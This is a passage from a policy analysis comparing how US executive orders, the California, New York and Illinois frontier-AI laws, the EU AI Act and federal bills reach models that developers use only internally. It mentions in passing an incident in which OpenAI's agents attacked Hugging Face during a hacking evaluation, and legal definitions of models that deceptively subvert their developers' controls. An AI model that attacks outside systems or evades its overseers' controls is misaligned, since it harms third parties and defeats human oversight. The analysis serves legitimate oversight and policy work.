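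Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training is slower, so officials could have known about the cluster well before it produced a reportable model.

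The duty applied whether or not a model was used or released, so it covered internal-only models above the threshold. A company had to report the training it was doing or planning, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. It didn't have to report internal use itself, so officials could have learned that a model existed and was good at hacking without learning how many employees or agents were using it.

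The order gave officials the company's own test results but no access to the model, so a government tester who doubted those results still needed the company's consent to check them. The reporting duty overlapped with the first testing agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic, for about five months, from August 2024 to January 2025. During that time, officials could learn from the reports which models to ask for and use the agreements to request them, a combination that nothing has replaced.

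Section 4.2 named no penalty but relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under that act, anyone who wilfully withholds required information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might deter an executive.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could try to restore the reporting duty without Congress, though a company might challenge this use of a law about industrial supply. Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

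### California's SB 53

California was the first state to fill part of the gap, with SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer deploys a model by giving a "third party" access to use, modify or copy it, or to build it into other software. Giving the model to twenty banks would normally count, so the definition covers releases to trusted partners as well as to the public. Staff are not a third party, so a model used only inside its developer never requires a transparency report.

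The definition also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give CAISI an internal-only model without being required to publish anything about it, which removes one possible excuse for refusing.

The law has separate provisions for internal use. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from models that circumvent oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

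The office, which normally prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, now has a legal right, which CAISI lacks, to learn something about how companies use their most capable models. But it receives only a summary of the company's own assessment and has no right to test the model. The law requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarise. That developer might be breaking its own framework, but only if it wrote the framework precisely enough.

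The risk must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade control. A model that repeatedly breaks into companies and does a few million dollars of damage might never appear in a summary.

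The same problem affects incident reports, which developers owe the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except during an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation of hacking, so the exception probably wouldn't apply, but OpenAI could still dispute whether its agents had deceived anyone.

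The revenue threshold also leaves out Safe Superintelligence, which presumably earns far less than $500 million a year. It has the clearest plan of any company to keep its models in-house, yet it would not have to send the state summaries of internal use.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 17 hours.

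#### Giving a voluntary promise legal force

SB 53 could still strengthen a testing agreement, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same penalty. Suppose a company promised in its framework to offer CAISI every new model at least seven days before wide internal use. If it then put a model into wide internal use without telling anyone, California could sue, even though the agreement with CAISI was voluntary.

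The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least know. This would be much better than an unpublished memorandum, but it depends on companies choosing to make precise promises, and they have an obvious reason to keep the wording vague.

California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could help in a similar way, because it isn't limited to statements made to the state. A large developer that knowingly sent CAISI a false account of a dangerous internal model might break this law, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

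The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. CAISI could therefore learn from them about a model that a company has failed to mention. This protection doesn't cover ordinary engineers who merely notice that the model exists, although other whistleblower laws may protect them.

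### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an extensive amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation now costs a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

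The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, so internal use does not count as deployment there either. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that wants a schedule other than the usual three months needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state.

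A more important difference is that New York's office may pass the summaries to "other governmental entities", which could include CAISI. California's clause on sharing information with the federal government covers incident reports and reports from employees but doesn't mention internal-use summaries. CAISI might therefore learn about a model from New York and could then ask to test it.

New York's office can also make rules, and the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps require developers to list their internal models above a certain capability, without a new statute. The office would have to show that such a rule served safety and transparency, and a developer might argue that the rule went beyond what legislators intended.

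One section of the New York act is broader than the act's definition of deployment. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. That wording clearly covers a model that only staff use. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act doesn't require it to list any models. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty.

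The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A popular product will almost certainly meet that condition because New Yorkers use it. A model that a few researchers run in California, on servers in Texas, might not.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, again defines deployment in terms of third-party access, but it excludes access for "researching, developing, or evaluating" a model. Developers can therefore let outside researchers study an unreleased model slightly more easily than in California.

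The Illinois act adds an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act also requires a framework for managing risks from internal use, so the audit should cover models that are never released to the public.

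According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor might reasonably ask for internal test results or records of who used a model, but it would be harder to argue that checking compliance requires 220 hacking runs on the model.

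The state learns less than the auditor. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the bill's final passage, the company publishes a redacted audit report and sends the state the same copy. If the state asks to see the report, the company can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Details of a powerful internal-only model could plausibly fall under all four.

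Finding an independent auditor could also be hard. A company can't use an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. A lawyer would need to review Accenture's business ties with Anthropic closely before Accenture audited Anthropic under the Illinois act. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

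Even the rule on keeping audit reports was written with released models in mind. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. If a company has never deployed its only frontier model, it is unclear when the five years would begin.

As in New York, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state's emergency management agency and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

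A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would link state law more directly to federal testing. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would satisfy one of the bill's duties by entering into a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. This would give companies a legal reason to sign an agreement without requiring them to. The bill's effect on internal-only models would depend on whether the agreement had to cover them.

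### When a model reaches the European market

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra duties, including testing the models, securing them and reporting serious incidents.

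Most of the duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. Article 3 of the act defines this as "the first making available" of the model on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

The main text of the EU AI Act has no clear rule for a model that only its developer uses. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to third parties, as long as that use doesn't affect people's rights.

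A lawyer arguing that the act covers internal-only models would start with the limits of that exemption, which applies only to non-essential processes. The exemption would have little point if all internal processes were already outside the act. In line with this argument, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give internal use that is essential to a product or service as an example of placing a model on the market. For instance, a company's product may depend on an unreleased model that checks every customer's request for signs of misuse, even though no customer has access to the model.

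The act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If one version is on sale in Europe, the provider's duties could extend to a more dangerous version that it keeps in-house. This could cover many cases, since developers often make several variants of one underlying model.

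The opposing lawyer would reply that supplying a model requires a recipient other than the company itself. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create an obligation that the article lacks. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If all the users and computers are in California, it is hard to see what the company has placed on the Union market, even if the model indirectly improves a service sold in Paris.

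The word "essential" is also open to argument. If an internal model writes most of a product's code, the company could say that its engineers used to write that code and could do so again. If the model designs the product's successor, the company could call the work research.

The narrower interpretation seems more convincing for a separate model that a company uses only for research, such as Internal Model 1. The broader one is more convincing for a model that runs part of a live service, or for a variant of a model already on sale. The dispute will probably stay open until the Commission takes up a case and a court reviews it.

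If the act does apply, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can bring in independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw it. Restriction or withdrawal would achieve little for a model that was never on the market.

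A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act gave the Commission these powers from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

#### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for risk management along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

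A signatory that followed this closely would assess a model before its staff relied on it. But the AI Office receives the full report around the time the model reaches the market, so officials might not learn about months of internal use until afterwards. The code is also voluntary and can't extend the act's reach, so the Commission couldn't use it to demand access to a model that falls outside the act.

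### Federal bills and the companies' own proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the bill that comes closest to compulsory federal testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide material such as code, training data and model weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

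The bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company couldn't deploy a system without complying with the programme, but that restriction wouldn't stop its own staff from using one. Developers must also take part in the programme and provide material, and these duties aren't expressly limited to systems they intend to deploy. Officials could therefore argue for access to an internal-only model, while the developer would reply that the whole programme is about preparing systems for release. Legislators could settle the matter by adding the phrase "including internal use".

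The daily penalty is more serious than the state fines. Its $1 million minimum is nearly three-quarters of a day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but under 1% for a company a hundred times larger. Officials could seek more than the minimum.

Other bills would have established the American testing centre permanently in law. In 2024, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act included the centre under its earlier name, and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act proposed a similar one. Neither became law. Both relied on voluntary cooperation, so they didn't need to define deployment to determine which models a company had to submit. A statute of this kind would not help officials find a model that a developer preferred to hide, but it could still help with internal-only models by preventing a cabinet secretary from closing or renaming the centre, funding earlier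 tests, and stating that the centre's work includes systems companies use as well as those they sell.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, less than two months after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Legislators can no longer assume that every large developer will oppose mandatory rules. But if a law defines "deployment" as California does, a company can support mandatory testing before deployment and still keep its internal models outside the rules.

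Amodei's November proposal is clearer on this point because it includes internal training and use, which would directly address the gap left by the American state laws. But it is one company leader's proposal, and Congress would still have to decide who does the testing, when it starts and what happens after a bad result. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

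### Whether testing should be compulsory

The main argument for requiring testing by law is that voluntary agreements work worst for the companies that most need examining, because a reckless or secretive developer won't volunteer. If a model is used only inside the company, no customer or journalist can find the problems the company missed.

A model used only inside its developer can still harm people outside the company. Hugging Face had no contract that could have made OpenAI test Internal Model 1 more carefully, and it had no way of knowing the model existed. Governments commonly regulate an activity when the people at risk can't protect themselves by refusing to buy something.

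A legal requirement could also make it easier for a careful company to cooperate. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that limits a model's use for two weeks may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If the law imposes the same delay on both, neither gains an advantage, although foreign competitors might.

The most practical objection is that the government isn't ready. CAISI would struggle to regularly test even the five companies with agreements. If a law barred companies from using a model until officials had finished testing it, a shortage of testers could hold up research across the industry. Officials might respond by running short, easy tests and approving everything, which would give false reassurance.

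Compulsion might also make developers less candid. OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access in 2025 partly because it wanted help. A company that expected a fine might send every answer through its lawyers and provide only what the statute required. That loss of candor would matter, but it isn't inevitable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, where they have legal powers over the operators but still work alongside the staff every day.

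Officials could also misuse the power. An administration could delay a critic's research, favour a competitor, or take a model for its own intelligence work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the sudden removal of CAISI's director give grounds for this worry. A company can at least leave a voluntary agreement, but a compulsory scheme would need other safeguards, such as an independent agency, quick appeals to a court, and a ban on using the model for anything except testing.

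Definitions, especially compute thresholds, may also become outdated, and Congress rarely updates technical laws quickly. California's approach helps because a state department must review the act's main definitions every year and recommend changes.

These objections are much stronger against requiring developers to get a licence to use a model than against requiring them to disclose it. A one-page notice takes a developer almost no effort, needs few officials to read it and doesn't delay research. Testers would also no longer have to rely on a voluntary promise to learn that an internal-only model exists. A duty to give access on request is harder to design, but it needn't stop the developer from using the model during the test. The case for making developers wait for permission is weaker until the government has more testers and better tests.

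The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument and status | Words that decide its reach | Does it cover internal use? | What the government gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" | Yes, because the duty began with training | Information, including the developer's test results | None in section 4.2; up to $10,000 or a year in prison under the Defense Production Act |
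| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Deploy: "to make a frontier model available to a third party" | Not as deployment; separate duties cover internal use | Information: summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same definition of "deploy" | Not as deployment; separate duties cover internal use | Information, which the state can share with other government bodies | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
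| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Deployment to a "third party", except for research, development or evaluation | Not as deployment; separate duties cover internal use | Information: summaries and redacted audit reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (enforcement powers since August 2026) | "the first making available"; exemption for some "purely internal processes" | Disputed | Information and, if the act applies, testing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
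| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | "entire model lifecycle" | Yes, for models within the act | Information, mostly around market release | None of its own |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not enacted) | Access outside the developer's custody | Not as deployment; arguable under the duty to take part | Information and testing | At least $1 million a day |
| 2024 bills for a federal testing centre (not enacted) | Voluntary cooperation | Only with the developer's consent | Testing by consent | None for refusing a test |
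| Amodei's proposal (November 2026) | Internal training and use as well as release | Yes | Information and testing | Left for legislators to set |
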